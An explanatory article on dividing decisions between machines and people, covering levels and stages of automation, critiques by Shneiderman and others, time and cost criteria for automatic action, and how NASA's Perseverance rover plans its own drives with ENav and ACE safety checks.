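# Autonomous control and decision support: when an AI system should act alone and when a person should decide

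## Autonomous control, decision support and the levels between them

Autonomous control and decision support are two ways of dividing work between a machine and a person. Under autonomous control, the machine computes a result from its data and acts on it. A Mars rover, for example, steers around a rock before anyone on Earth has seen it. A decision-support system also computes a result from data, but a person decides what to do with it. In a welfare office, a caseworker might read a risk score, a number that ranks people or cases by the predicted chance of some outcome, and then decide whether to look into a claim.

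An autonomous system pursues a goal that people have set, choosing and carrying out its actions without approval for each one. A decision-support system gathers information, analyses it or recommends something, and a person makes the decision. Neither kind of system has to be very intelligent. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. It distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence, which an autonomous system may or may not use, and from automation. In its 2003 design standard, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, used "automation" for any function that a person used to perform and a device now performs by itself. A dishwasher meets that definition, but a rover avoiding a rock does something more, since nobody planned the particular turn it makes.

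*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) sets out three terms that aerospace engineers use for how closely a person is involved in each action. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it, which suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it acts with no person watching in time to step in, perhaps because regular communication is impossible. The caseworker is in the loop, while the rover's operators are out of it during the swerve, though they chose where the rover should go.

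Machine-learning researchers often use "human-in-the-loop" differently. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, reserve the phrase for systems where the AI decides and people supply labels, corrections or advice, as when users give feedback to a video recommender. Where the person decides, they write "AI-in-the-loop". Their example is a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury and gets a prompt from her software that the patient has diabetes. She may keep the prescription because the patient is in acute pain, or change it because nobody had told her about the diabetes. Hobbs and Li's usage is more helpful for deciding who holds authority, because it specifies when a person must give approval. But Natarajan and colleagues' practical conclusion holds under either usage. The accuracy of the physician's software is a poor measure of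 whether patients do better, and finding that out requires studying the physician and the software together.

The three positions also leave out an arrangement that works well, in which the machine monitors the person. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter leaves the flying to the pilot and tracks the aircraft's path relative to the ground. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, without waiting for the pilot's approval. Its designers ranked their requirements, in order, as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", so it acts only after the point at which a pilot would have acted. Hobbs and Li report that it has saved 13 pilots since the F-16 fleet received it in 2014.

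### How a feedback loop works

Machines that hold something steady without a person's help, such as a room's temperature or an aircraft's pitch, use a feedback loop. In a house thermostat, the sensor is a thermometer, and the setpoint, the value to be held, is the temperature the resident has chosen. The controller compares the thermometer's reading with the setpoint. If the setpoint is 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 18, the error is two degrees, and the controller switches on the heating. The heating is the actuator, the part that changes the physical world. As the room warms, the thermometer takes a new reading and the controller repeats the comparison. The loop uses no information about why the room got cold, so it makes the same correction for an open window as for a frosty night.

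A simple thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, but many controllers vary the correction with the size of the error. In the simplest version, the controller multiplies the error by a fixed number, the gain, so an aircraft whose nose is two degrees too low gets twice the correction of one whose nose is one degree too low. This is written *u = K(r − y)*, where *r* is the setpoint, *y* the measurement, *K* the gain and *u* the command to the actuator. Engineers call the rule that turns measurements into commands the control law.

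A controller needs fresh measurements. When a reading arrives late, the controller corrects an error that has since changed, so it overshoots, and it may then overshoot in the other direction. Putting a person in the controller's place adds the same kind of delay. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, give the rule of thumb that people can handle only control tasks below about one hertz, or one cycle per second. This figure is not an experimental result, and the real limit must vary with the task, but it illustrates why a fast control loop leaves no time for a person's approval.

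The resident still chooses the temperature, 20 degrees, but the thermostat switches the boiler on and off without her, and she would not want to do that herself. Much of the argument about levels of automation depends on whether people use "control" to mean setting the goal or choosing each action.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and machines came from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, particularly their manipulators and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine that a person operates from a distance. Murky water and signal delays made remote control difficult, and the computers of the time could not run such a vehicle alone, so it made sense to let the machine work on its own for short periods. For example, an operator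 could program an arm to turn a nut, tug at it to check whether it was free, and repeat until it was, without a new command for each turn.

Their scale has ten levels. The wording most engineers know comes from a later restatement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases that wording and adds the person's position in the loop at each level.

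| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Decides, with support |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decides, with support |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Decides, with support |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
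| 7 | Acts, then always reports to the person | On the loop if the person can still step in, otherwise out |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the person asks | As at level 7 |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report | Usually out of the loop |
| 10 | Chooses and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

Decision support covers levels two to five, where nothing happens without a person's decision, and autonomy begins at level six. The border is less sharp than it looks on the scale, which leaves out how long a person has to veto an action. A system that allows a day to veto a stopped payment and one that allows half a second to veto an evasive manoeuvre are both at level six, but only the first gives a person a real choice.

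A single number also can't show that a system automates some parts of a task more than others. The 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. Suppose the caseworker's software collects wage records and payment histories without her asking, and computes the risk score from them. She decides whether to suspend the payment. If she clicks "suspend", the software stops the payment and sends the letter. The level of automation is high for acquiring information, analysing it and carrying out the action, but low for choosing the action. An observer who had to give this system one number could defend a four, because the caseworker decides, or something much higher, because she does so little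 else.

Separating the stages also shows that the caseworker bases her decision on evidence that software selected and weighed before she opened the file. A single level would hide this. If a wage record belongs to someone else with the same name, the mistake happened two stages before her decision, and she can catch it only if she has the time and the means to check the records behind the score.

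### Shneiderman's objection and the defence of levels

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks the scale has misled designers for decades. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that putting human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a line implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He admits that his own textbook did this too. He finds the same mistake in the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars, which run from no automation to full autonomy.

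His alternative has two axes, one for human control and one for automation, which give four quadrants. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. Piano playing and bicycle riding are high on human control and low on automation, since the point is to do them oneself. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers are high on automation and low on human control, because they leave no time for anyone to intervene. He wants most designs for complex and poorly understood tasks to be high on both. He also marks two danger zones at the edges. One is excessive human control, where people make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. The other is excessive automation, where he places the automatic trim system of the Boeing 737 MAX.

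Shneiderman applies the scheme to hospital pain relief. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed dose and is low on both automation and human control. A machine that sets the dose from body sensors is more automatic, but the sensors do not measure the pain the patient feels. A handheld trigger gives the patient control, but it needs a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses and a cap on the total to prevent an overdose. His preferred design keeps the trigger, lets software fit the dose to the patient and the disease, and adds a control centre where hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices.

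That last design is probably the best of the four, and it shows how much depends on the meaning of "control". The patient decides when to ask for relief, but the software sets the dose and can refuse the request. Sheridan and Verplank's levels measure who has authority over a given action, so the machine ranks high on them. Shneiderman's vertical axis measures something closer to whether the person can get what she intends. A thermostat scores well on his axis for the same reason, even though the boiler fires without anyone's approval. The two schemes mostly measure different things, so both can be right. For any single action, though, the trade-off between human and machine control remains, because the system must either stop the payment without the caseworker's approval or wait for her to approve it.

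Another defence of levels is that Sheridan, as quoted by Canellas and Haga (2020), wrote that the scale was never intended to be "a prescription for designing automation". He also thought the American road safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles were a poor use of the idea. This defends the intent behind the scale more than the scale itself, because Shneiderman's complaint is about how designers came to use it.

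The four stages are a stronger defence. Shneiderman dismisses them as a refinement that still treats full automation as the goal. That seems unfair, because Parasuraman and colleagues made the effect on human performance their main test of how far to automate each function. In the slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley goes further, setting the level separately for each function and letting it shift over time as needs change. A designer then no longer has to pick one point on a scale.

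Defenders also argue that levels have predictive value. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends a trade-off model based on the "degree of automation", a single measure that combines stages and levels. According to lecture slides hosted by NASA, a higher degree brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails. The proposed reason for the greater problems is a loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what a system is doing now and what it will do next. Similarly, Endsley says in *From Here to Autonomy* that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less able to take over when they must.

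Researchers dispute how far this holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the existing data can support design decisions in complex workplaces and call the model's predictive value questionable. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that, as the title indicates, their critics' evidence did not properly test the prediction. The lumberjack effect is the idea that the more a system automates, the worse people perform when the automation fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. If the prediction is right, the tension between automation and human control comes partly from people themselves, and relabelling the axes will not remove it. Good design might reduce it. The slides that NASA hosts propose making the system's workings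 more visible to the operator, and Shneiderman recommends much the same. His framework cannot yet settle the matter because it has no agreed way to measure either axis, which he lists as a task for future research.

EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports another complaint, from a review by the engineer David Kaber, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. For a welfare office, this may matter more than the other complaints. A caseworker may carry the blame for a wrong suspension at either level four or level five, however much of the work the software did.

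### The claim to test

The examples of the rover and the caseworker suggest that, in general, autonomy suits remote or fast physical control and decision support suits social and economic judgement. Shneiderman's sorting of cases gives this rule some support. His examples of full computer control are nearly all physical devices that must act at once. In medicine, law and finance, he thinks people may have time to reflect on a recommendation and consult colleagues.

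Natarajan and colleagues instead divide tasks by how well defined their context is. They think automation works best in well-defined contexts and people are most needed in poorly defined ones, and that the two kinds of problem are nested inside each other. Spotting a known interaction between two drugs, for example, is a well-defined task within the much less defined one of diagnosing a patient. On this view, a welfare office contains jobs that a machine could do alone, such as checking an address against a register, and a Mars mission contains judgements that people should make, such as which rock to study for a week. The rule about physical and social tasks would then be a rough guide that happens to fit many cases. Counterexamples to that rule would be a social decision that goes better without a person, or a fast physical system that does harm because nobody could overrule it.

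## How to decide whether a machine should act alone

Engineers have published several sets of criteria for dividing decisions between machines and people. Most concern how quickly someone must decide, how well sensors capture the situation and how much harm a mistake would do. A designer can therefore apply them to social tasks, such as deciding a welfare payment, as readily as to physical ones, such as driving a rover.

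One of the shortest sets comes from NASA, where Fong (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, lists six conditions under which "autonomy is needed":

- Decisions have to come faster than communication allows, because of delay, low bandwidth or gaps between contacts.
- Time-critical decisions, such as those about control or life support, have to happen on board.
- The vehicle holds richer data than it can send home, and can decide better with it.
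- Local decisions make the whole system more robust and less complex.
- Autonomy reduces cost or improves performance.
- Manual control varies too much with the operator's training and proficiency.

Fong puts all six under one heading, but only a lack of time makes autonomy strictly necessary. If a spacecraft's battery will overheat in three minutes and a radio signal takes ten minutes to reach Earth, NASA's engineers can't respond in time, no matter how many are on duty.

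Even then, the lack of time determines only where the decision must be made, and a person may be there to make it. Fong counts personnel as part of a system and notes that either humans or software can perform the functions that make up autonomy. Astronauts who repair a pump without calling Earth are autonomous in his sense, and he points out that decision-support software can make a crew less dependent on mission control. A machine has to act alone only if nobody on board can respond fast enough either. Airliners carry a system that warns of nearby traffic and may advise the pilot to climb or descend. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American professional society for aerospace, classes this system as a decision aid because the pilot still flies the manoeuvre. The pilot has to decide quickly, but the warning comes early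 enough to allow it.

Rich on-board data makes autonomy necessary only when the radio link cannot carry the data and the event is brief. Fong mentions plumes and weather, which may be gone before anyone on Earth sees a picture. A rock will still be there next week, so sending the pictures to Earth only causes a delay.

The other conditions describe convenience. Cost or performance is the loosest of them, since it would cover any job that a machine does more cheaply, including a caseworker's. The FAA's design standard is much stricter, allowing automation only where performance improves without any loss of human involvement, situation awareness or human performance. A system that saved money but left its operators unaware of what it was doing could meet Fong's condition and break the FAA's rule. But the FAA's rule is hard to apply as written, because nearly all automation, even a thermostat,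 reduces human involvement in something.

Unacceptable variability between operators is harder to classify. Autonomy may be close to necessary if operators differ so much that some will crash the vehicle. When the differences are smaller, someone has to decide how much variation to accept, and a machine that removes it will also make its own mistakes consistently.

### How little time is too little

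Nuclear regulators have tried to quantify when a fault is too fast for a person to handle. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from the British regulator ONR, calls for safety systems to start automatically in fast-acting faults, typically those that leave less than about 30 minutes to respond. The systems should then need no human intervention to do their job.

A thirty-minute limit probably makes sense for a control room where several alarms sound together and the first explanation may be wrong. An operator can press a button in seconds, but that is the last and easiest part of responding to a failure. A review of research on failure detection from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, cites Curry and Gai (1976), who split the response into detecting the failure, identifying it and correcting it. Operators can go wrong at any of these points if they misunderstand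 how the system works.

American regulators took up the same problem in 1978. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17* concerns a time criterion for operator actions and when a plant needs automatic actuation instead. At some existing reactors, operators had to switch the emergency cooling by hand from injecting stored water to recirculating it after a pipe broke. The time they had depended on the size of the break, so no single limit in minutes could fit every case, even for this one task.

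ONR also lets operators start a safety system, but says they should not be able to cancel a correct safety action. This is probably because an unnecessary shutdown costs money, while failing to shut down when necessary could release radiation. However, an operator who suspects a false reading has to judge whether the action is correct while the system is already carrying it out.

### A design procedure that starts with the operator

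The criteria so far treat the choice as between a machine and a person. Parasuraman and colleagues offer a procedure for designs in between, using their four stages of work and ten levels of automation. Consider a tank at a chemical plant, with a valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high. The designer first chooses which stages to automate: reading the pressure, judging whether it is dangerous, deciding to open the valve, or opening it. She then picks a provisional level of automation for each stage. For example, she might fully automate the readings, but have the software recommend opening the valve and wait for the operator's approval.

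Next the designer checks how the chosen level of automation would affect the operator. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) lists mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill as the four areas to examine. Approving every valve opening might add to the operator's workload if the alarm sounds often. After a hundred correct recommendations, he might approve the next one without looking at the gauge. If the valve opened by itself for five years, he might forget how to vent the tank by hand. If an effect looks bad, the designer changes the level of automation and checks again.

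She turns only then to what Parasuraman calls secondary criteria, which include the reliability of the automation, the risks of its decisions and how easily it fits with other systems. The argument for this order is that a plant with a reliable controller can still be dangerous if the operator can't cope when the controller fails. The order may surprise an engineer, who would reject an unreliable valve controller before considering the operator's skills.

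The procedure is useful as a checklist, but it gives a designer no way to weigh one criterion against another, such as a small loss of awareness against a large gain in speed. Parasuraman himself says that combining qualitative and quantitative methods is an important need for future research. It is also unclear whether anyone can predict from a design how it will affect the operator. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt it because human-factors models were of little use in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. If they are right, the designer of the valve has to test her choice with real operators before she can trust it.

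### Skills, rules and judgement

Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they take, building on a classification by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based behaviour is a practised, nearly automatic response to the gap between the actual state and the intended one, much like a feedback loop. Pilots use it to hold an aircraft's heading, altitude and airspeed. Rule-based behaviour means following a stored procedure, as when a warning light comes on and the pilot looks up the steps in a manual. Knowledge-based behaviour means forming a plan from an understanding of the situation. Cummings adds expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge under very different conditions. Uncertainty tends to rise along this scale, and the strength of people relative to machines rises with it.

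She considers skill-based tasks the best candidates for automation, but only if the sensors are reliable. People have a lag of about half a second between nerve and muscle, and they struggle to keep their attention on a task for more than 20 to 30 minutes. She considers rule-based tasks merely possible candidates, and the rules must be well established and tested. Recognising which rule applies is often the hard part. A route planner, for instance, can find the quickest road without any information about the accident blocking it.

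One event can involve several kinds of task. When an Airbus lost thrust in both engines over New York in 2009, the captain made the knowledge-based decision to land on the Hudson River, while the flight computers calculated the ideal glide speed and adjusted the pitch, which pilots find difficult to maintain by hand.

Cummings's scheme has held up better than her claims about what computers cannot do. In 2014 she called a program that recognised cats in unlabelled pictures with 15.8 percent accuracy a recent "breakthrough", and she thought a traffic officer's gestures would be extremely difficult for a driverless car to interpret. Machines have since taken on many tasks that seemed out of reach then, so a list of tasks that only people can do is a poor basis for a design. The amount of uncertainty in a task is a more durable test. In 2025 AIAA still found that aerospace systems largely rely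 on people to handle complex failures and events that nobody planned for.

Fong's and Cummings's criteria conflict when a situation is both urgent and unfamiliar. The uncertainty is a reason to let a person decide, but a person cannot respond quickly enough, which favours the machine. AIAA calls the handling of such cases a significant gap in the development of autonomous systems. Run-time assurance is a partial remedy. A separate monitor watches a complex controller and modifies its commands if they would take the vehicle outside limits that engineers set beforehand. This restricts the damage as long as those limits still make sense in the unfamiliar situation.

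When there is more time, people and machines can share the uncertain part of the work. Cummings reports an experiment in which one operator directed several robots in a search. When the operator could coach the automation, results were up to 50 percent better than when it ran alone.

### Comparing expected costs

A designer who has to weigh speed against accuracy can compare expected costs. The expected cost of an error is its probability multiplied by what it costs when it happens. Let *m* be the machine's error rate and *Cₘ* the cost of one of its errors, let *h* and *Cₕ* be the same quantities for the human, and let *W* be the cost of waiting for the human to decide. On this test the machine should act alone if

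*m × Cₘ < h × Cₕ + W*

This version of the valve example uses invented numbers. An automatic controller opens the valve as soon as the pressure alarm sounds. In 2 percent of alarms, the sensor is faulty and the opening is a mistake. An operator checks a second gauge first and makes the same mistake in 1 percent of alarms. A mistaken opening wastes $10,000 of gas, and each minute of waiting costs $100 in strain on the tank.

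If the check takes five minutes, the machine costs $200 per alarm and the operator costs $600, of which $500 is for waiting, so the machine should act alone. If someone installs the second gauge in the control room and the check takes 30 seconds, the operator's cost falls to $150 and the operator should decide.

Now suppose the error is harder to undo because the valve cannot close again until engineers replace a seal. A mistaken opening then stops the plant and costs $100,000. The operator is now the cheaper choice if the check takes five minutes, but the machine is cheaper again if it takes twenty.

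| Can the valve close again? | Time to check | Machine's cost per alarm | Operator's cost per alarm | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 minutes | $200 | $100 + $500 = $600 | Machine |
| Yes | 30 seconds | $200 | $100 + $50 = $150 | Operator |
| No | 5 minutes | $2,000 | $1,000 + $500 = $1,500 | Operator |
| No | 20 minutes | $2,000 | $1,000 + $2,000 = $3,000 | Machine |

When an error causes the same loss whoever makes it, the longest delay worth accepting is *(m − h) × C / w*, where *m* and *h* are the machine's and the person's chances of error, *C* is the loss from an error, and *w* is the loss from each minute of delay. That gives one minute for the valve that closes again and ten minutes for the one that does not. If the person is no more accurate than the machine, no delay is worth accepting. The fact that an action can't be undone is therefore a reason to wait for a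 person only if the person is likely to decide better.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The example assumes that each minute of delay costs $100, but a real tank might sustain almost no damage for eight minutes and burst in the ninth. The decision then depends on whether the operator can respond before a deadline, much like ONR's 30 minutes. A controller might reasonably refer the decision to the operator when the pressure rises slowly and open the valve itself when the pressure jumps.

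The simple formula also treats all errors alike. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a fuller criterion for detecting failures, which separates misses from false alarms and accounts for how often failures occur. A change in that frequency can change whether the machine should act alone, even if the machine and the person stay the same.

Another example with invented numbers illustrates this, leaving out the cost of waiting. Suppose the tank's pressure is dangerous in one hour out of 10,000. The machine misses 1 percent of dangerous hours and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of normal ones. The operator misses 10 percent but raises a false alarm in 0.01 percent. If a miss costs $1 million and a false alarm $10,000, the machine's errors and the operator's errors each cost an average of about $11 an hour. If dangerous hours were ten times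 as common, the machine's errors would cost about $20 an hour and the operator's about $101. If they were ten times as rare, the machine's errors would still cost about $10 an hour, compared with $2 for the operator's, because nearly all of the machine's cost comes from false alarms.

### What the comparison assumes

Both calculations need measured error rates. For a machine, tests supply these only within its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which engineers have designed and tested it to work. A sensor fault that occurs once in twenty years may not appear in the tests. The operator's error rate is no more reliable, because it depends on the design. The same person may have a very different value of *h* when venting the tank by hand every week than after watching a controller do it for five years. The formula therefore has to account for the effects on the operator that Parasuraman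 and colleagues check first, and these are hard to estimate.

The comparison also needs an agreed measure of loss. The plant's owner can price the lost gas, but the neighbours who breathe it may want a different figure, and people disagree much more about how to value the harm of wrongly stopping a family's income. A list of research needs from HFES, the American professional society for human factors, includes ways to measure costs and benefits by what individuals value as well as in dollars. Even if people agree on the values, a hundred losses of $10,000 count the same in an average as one loss of $1 million. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and a designer who fears ruin more than waste might choose the option with the smaller worst-case loss.

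Finally, somebody has to notice the errors. An undetected mistake goes uncorrected and is recorded as a correct decision, which makes the measured error rate too low. Plant operators will probably notice if a valve vents by mistake, because the pressure falls. A caseworker who wrongly stops a payment may never learn of the mistake if the claimant does not know how to appeal.

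## Mars rovers: what the rover decides and what people decide

Perseverance, the car-sized NASA rover that landed on Mars in February 2021, steers itself around rocks on most of its drives. Its operators send it new instructions on most working days, but they can't steer it from moment to moment because a radio signal takes minutes to travel between the planets and the rover communicates only at scheduled times.

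Signals between Earth and Mars travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. They take about three minutes each way when Mars is at its closest, about 55 million kilometres away, and about 22 minutes when it is at its farthest, about 400 million kilometres away. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates Perseverance for NASA, gives the average distance as 225 million kilometres in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). At that distance, a signal takes 12.5 minutes each way.

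Suppose a signal takes 20 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth and back. The Space.com article *NASA's Perseverance rover is taking its own wheel for Mars drives* puts the rover's top speed at about 120 metres an hour. At that speed it would travel 40 metres between sending a picture of a rock and receiving a command to avoid it. If it stopped after every metre to wait for a reply, it would cover about three metres an hour, or 12 metres in the roughly four hours it can drive on a good day. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) reports that it drove 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025. A person nearby could easily steer such a slow vehicle, so this is a clear case of NASA's condition that decisions must come faster than communication allows.

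The schedule holds the rover up even longer than the signal delay does. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues explain in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that the rover generally has to stop driving to communicate with Earth or with a relay orbiter. The team plans five days a week, so Friday's instructions usually cover three sols, or Martian days. At some times of the year, the data from the latest drive arrive too late for the next planning shift. During those periods, operators could command a drive only every other sol if they had to see where the rover had stopped before planning the next one. In the comparison from the previous section, the loss from waiting for a person is therefore often a day of driving, even though the signal takes only minutes.

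About once every two years, Mars passes behind the Sun, which disrupts radio contact. IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars* reports that the rover went a month without moving during one of these periods, around the start of 2026, because sending commands was risky. Perseverance's operators rely on its autonomy for the hours or days between sets of instructions, but it stays parked when it is most cut off from Earth.

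### How Perseverance chooses the next metre

Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, is built around software called ENav (Enhanced Navigation). Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020) describe how ENav plans a drive in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*. The numbers below come from the set-up they simulated before the landing.

1. A pair of cameras photographs the ground ahead. The software compares the two pictures to compute how far away each point is.
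2. ENav adds these points to a height map, a grid in which each cell holds the average height of the ground there. It gives each patch of ground a cost, which rises with steepness and roughness. A patch that is far too steep, or that lies in a zone the operators have forbidden, gets an infinite cost.
3. ENav lists the paths the rover could take. The rover can't change its steering while it moves, so each path is a turn on the spot followed by two curves of three metres each. With 14 possible turns (including no turn) and 11 choices for each curve, there are 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, reaching about six metres ahead.
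4. It ranks the paths by the cost of the ground they cross, the time that steering takes and the estimated cost of getting from the end of the path to the goal.
5. Starting with the cheapest path, it checks at regular intervals whether the rover would be safe there. This check is called Approximate Clearance Evaluation, or ACE.
6. The rover drives only the first metre of the best path that has passed the check, or makes the first 30 degrees of the turn. Then it takes new pictures and the cycle starts again.

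The rover plans six metres of path but drives only one before planning again, because its cameras get a better view of the remaining five metres from closer up. This cycle is a feedback loop like the thermostat's, with a path planner as the controller.

The ranking matters because the rover's processor is slow. Each ACE check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds, so checking every path would require more than 22,000 checks and take over three minutes. The rover has to stop if it finishes its current metre before ENav has found a safe path. Engineers call this "overthinking", and simulations predicted it in 20 percent of planning cycles on difficult ground.

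Abcouwer and colleagues tried to reduce the number of ACE checks with a neural network that predicted where ACE would find danger. They trained it on 9,500 simulated height maps, and its predictions were 95.3 percent accurate on maps held back from training. They used the predictions only to reorder the list of paths, and ACE still had to approve a path before the rover could drive it. A wrong prediction could waste computing time, but it could not put the rover on a path that ACE had rejected. In simulation, the new ranking reduced the number of checks, and the rover reached its goal at least as often as before. ACE plays the same role as the monitor in run-time assurance.

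### Checking the worst case

ACE has to predict how the rover would sit on ground it has not reached. This is hard to compute exactly because the six wheels hang from linked arms, so the height of one wheel affects the position of the others. In *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) avoid the exact calculation by working out only the worst case.

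For each position along a path, ACE draws a box around all the ground each wheel might touch and finds the highest and lowest points in the box. From these heights and the geometry of the suspension, it calculates the greatest tilt and the smallest gap under the rover's belly that any combination of wheel heights could produce. If the worst case breaks a limit, ACE rejects the position. The calculation takes the same time on any ground, while exact methods take longer on rough ground.

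The simplest part is the rover's sideways tilt, *φ = arcsin((r − l) / d)*, where *r* and *l* are the heights of the right and left suspension joints and *d* is the distance between them. As an invented example, suppose the joints are two metres apart, and the ground could raise the left one by 0 to 10 centimetres and the right one by 0 to 20. The tilt is greatest when the right side is at its highest and the left at its lowest, which gives arcsin(0.2 / 2), or about 5.7 degrees. With a limit of 5 degrees, ACE would reject the position, even if the ground would actually raise the left side by 5 centimetres and the right by 10, a tilt of only 1.4 degrees.

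Otsu and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation of Martian ground. At one point ACE put the rover's possible forward tilt at about 10 degrees, when the actual tilt was about 1 degree. Such false alarms typically happened when a large rock lay in the box around a wheel but the wheel never rolled onto it.

The engineers accept such errors because rejecting a safe path leads to a detour, while accepting an unsafe one could end the mission, since nobody can go to Mars to repair the rover. Because ACE errs only by rejecting safe paths, people don't have to approve each path. They can examine the method and its limits once, on Earth, and the rover can then apply them thousands of times without supervision.

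However, the guarantee depends on an accurate height map. In simulations with a perfect map, the rover's true position always stayed within ACE's bounds. When the engineers drove a test rover called Athena for 130 metres over a slope at JPL, using real cameras, it stayed within them 98.74 percent of the time. The largest errors, about 3 degrees of tilt and 1.2 centimetres of clearance, came from mistakes in measuring the ground. Adding a 15-millimetre margin to the measured heights kept the rover within the bounds 100 percent of the time. But 130 metres is a short distance, and the engineers tested the margin on the same drives that had revealed the problem. A further 42 days of tests with a rover more like Perseverance gave better evidence that the whole system worked, but mostly did not measure ACE's contribution separately.

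To measure the drawbacks of ACE's caution, Otsu and colleagues simulated a rover driving to a point 20 metres away across flat, rocky fields, with 20 fields at each rock density. They compared ACE with their own version of GESTALT, the software on the earlier rovers Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity. GESTALT treats each rock as wider by the radius of the rover, so the rover never straddles one. The last column shows results for a planner with an exact safety check, which would be too slow for a real rover.

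| Ground covered by rocks | GESTALT | ACE | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Arrived in 40% of runs, with paths 33% longer than a straight line | Arrived in at least 95%, with almost no extra distance | Always arrived, with almost no extra distance |
| 15% | Never arrived | Arrived in at least 95%, with 12% extra distance | Always arrived, with almost no extra distance |
| 20% | Never arrived | Arrived much less often, with 33% extra distance | Always arrived, with 3% extra distance |

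ACE's caution is only a minor drawback until rocks cover more than about 15 percent of the ground. Most of Jezero Crater, where Perseverance landed, is less rocky than that, and the rover can usually go around the rockier patches.

Limits on tilt and clearance don't protect the rover from hazards that have no unusual shape. Rankin and colleagues write that AutoNav has only a "geometric understanding of the terrain". Loose sand can look like a smooth, easy path, so the operators have to mark possible sand traps on the map as keep-out zones.

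### How much of the driving is autonomous

Perseverance travelled 17.7 kilometres in its first Mars year, which is nearly two Earth years, and AutoNav evaluated 88 percent of that distance. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) gives the previous record as 2.4 kilometres, which Opportunity's software evaluated over 14 years. On 11 October 2026 Perseverance's total reached 45.22 kilometres, which Verma (2026), JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, reports as the farthest any vehicle has driven on another world. The old record was Opportunity's 45.16 kilometres. *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) reports that Opportunity took almost 15 years to drive that far, while Perseverance took five and a half and used AutoNav for about 90 percent of the distance. The corresponding figure for Curiosity,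 which landed in 2012, is about 6.2 percent, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also reports that over 90 percent of the driving was autonomous, but it breaks down the distance driven up to December 2025 by driving mode. The rover covered 75 percent of that distance in the mode in which it finds its own way around obstacles. For another 23 percent, it followed a path sent from Earth, whatever its image processing found. The 90 percent figure probably includes stretches where the software assessed the ground while the rover kept to a path that people had drawn, so 75 percent is the better estimate of how much of the route the rover chose. That is still about 12 times Curiosity's share.

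The team used AutoNav most intensively in March and April 2022, when it wanted to reach an ancient river delta as quickly as possible. Rankin and colleagues report that Perseverance covered 5,063 metres in 31 sols, more than in its first 13 months on Mars, and that AutoNav planned 94.8 percent of the distance. During the last three of those sols, the rover drove 699.9 metres without anyone checking its progress along the way. The operators added new waypoints each day without knowing exactly where the rover was. Of the 24 drives in the campaign, only one ended because AutoNav could find no safe path, and one because a software fault restarted the computer.

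The 94.8 percent reflects good route planning by people as well as good software. The delta was 2.4 kilometres away in a straight line, across sand ripples and rocky outcrops. The planners chose a 4.8-kilometre route around them because they expected AutoNav to cover 200 to 250 metres a sol on the easier ground, compared with less than 50 on many sols of the direct route.

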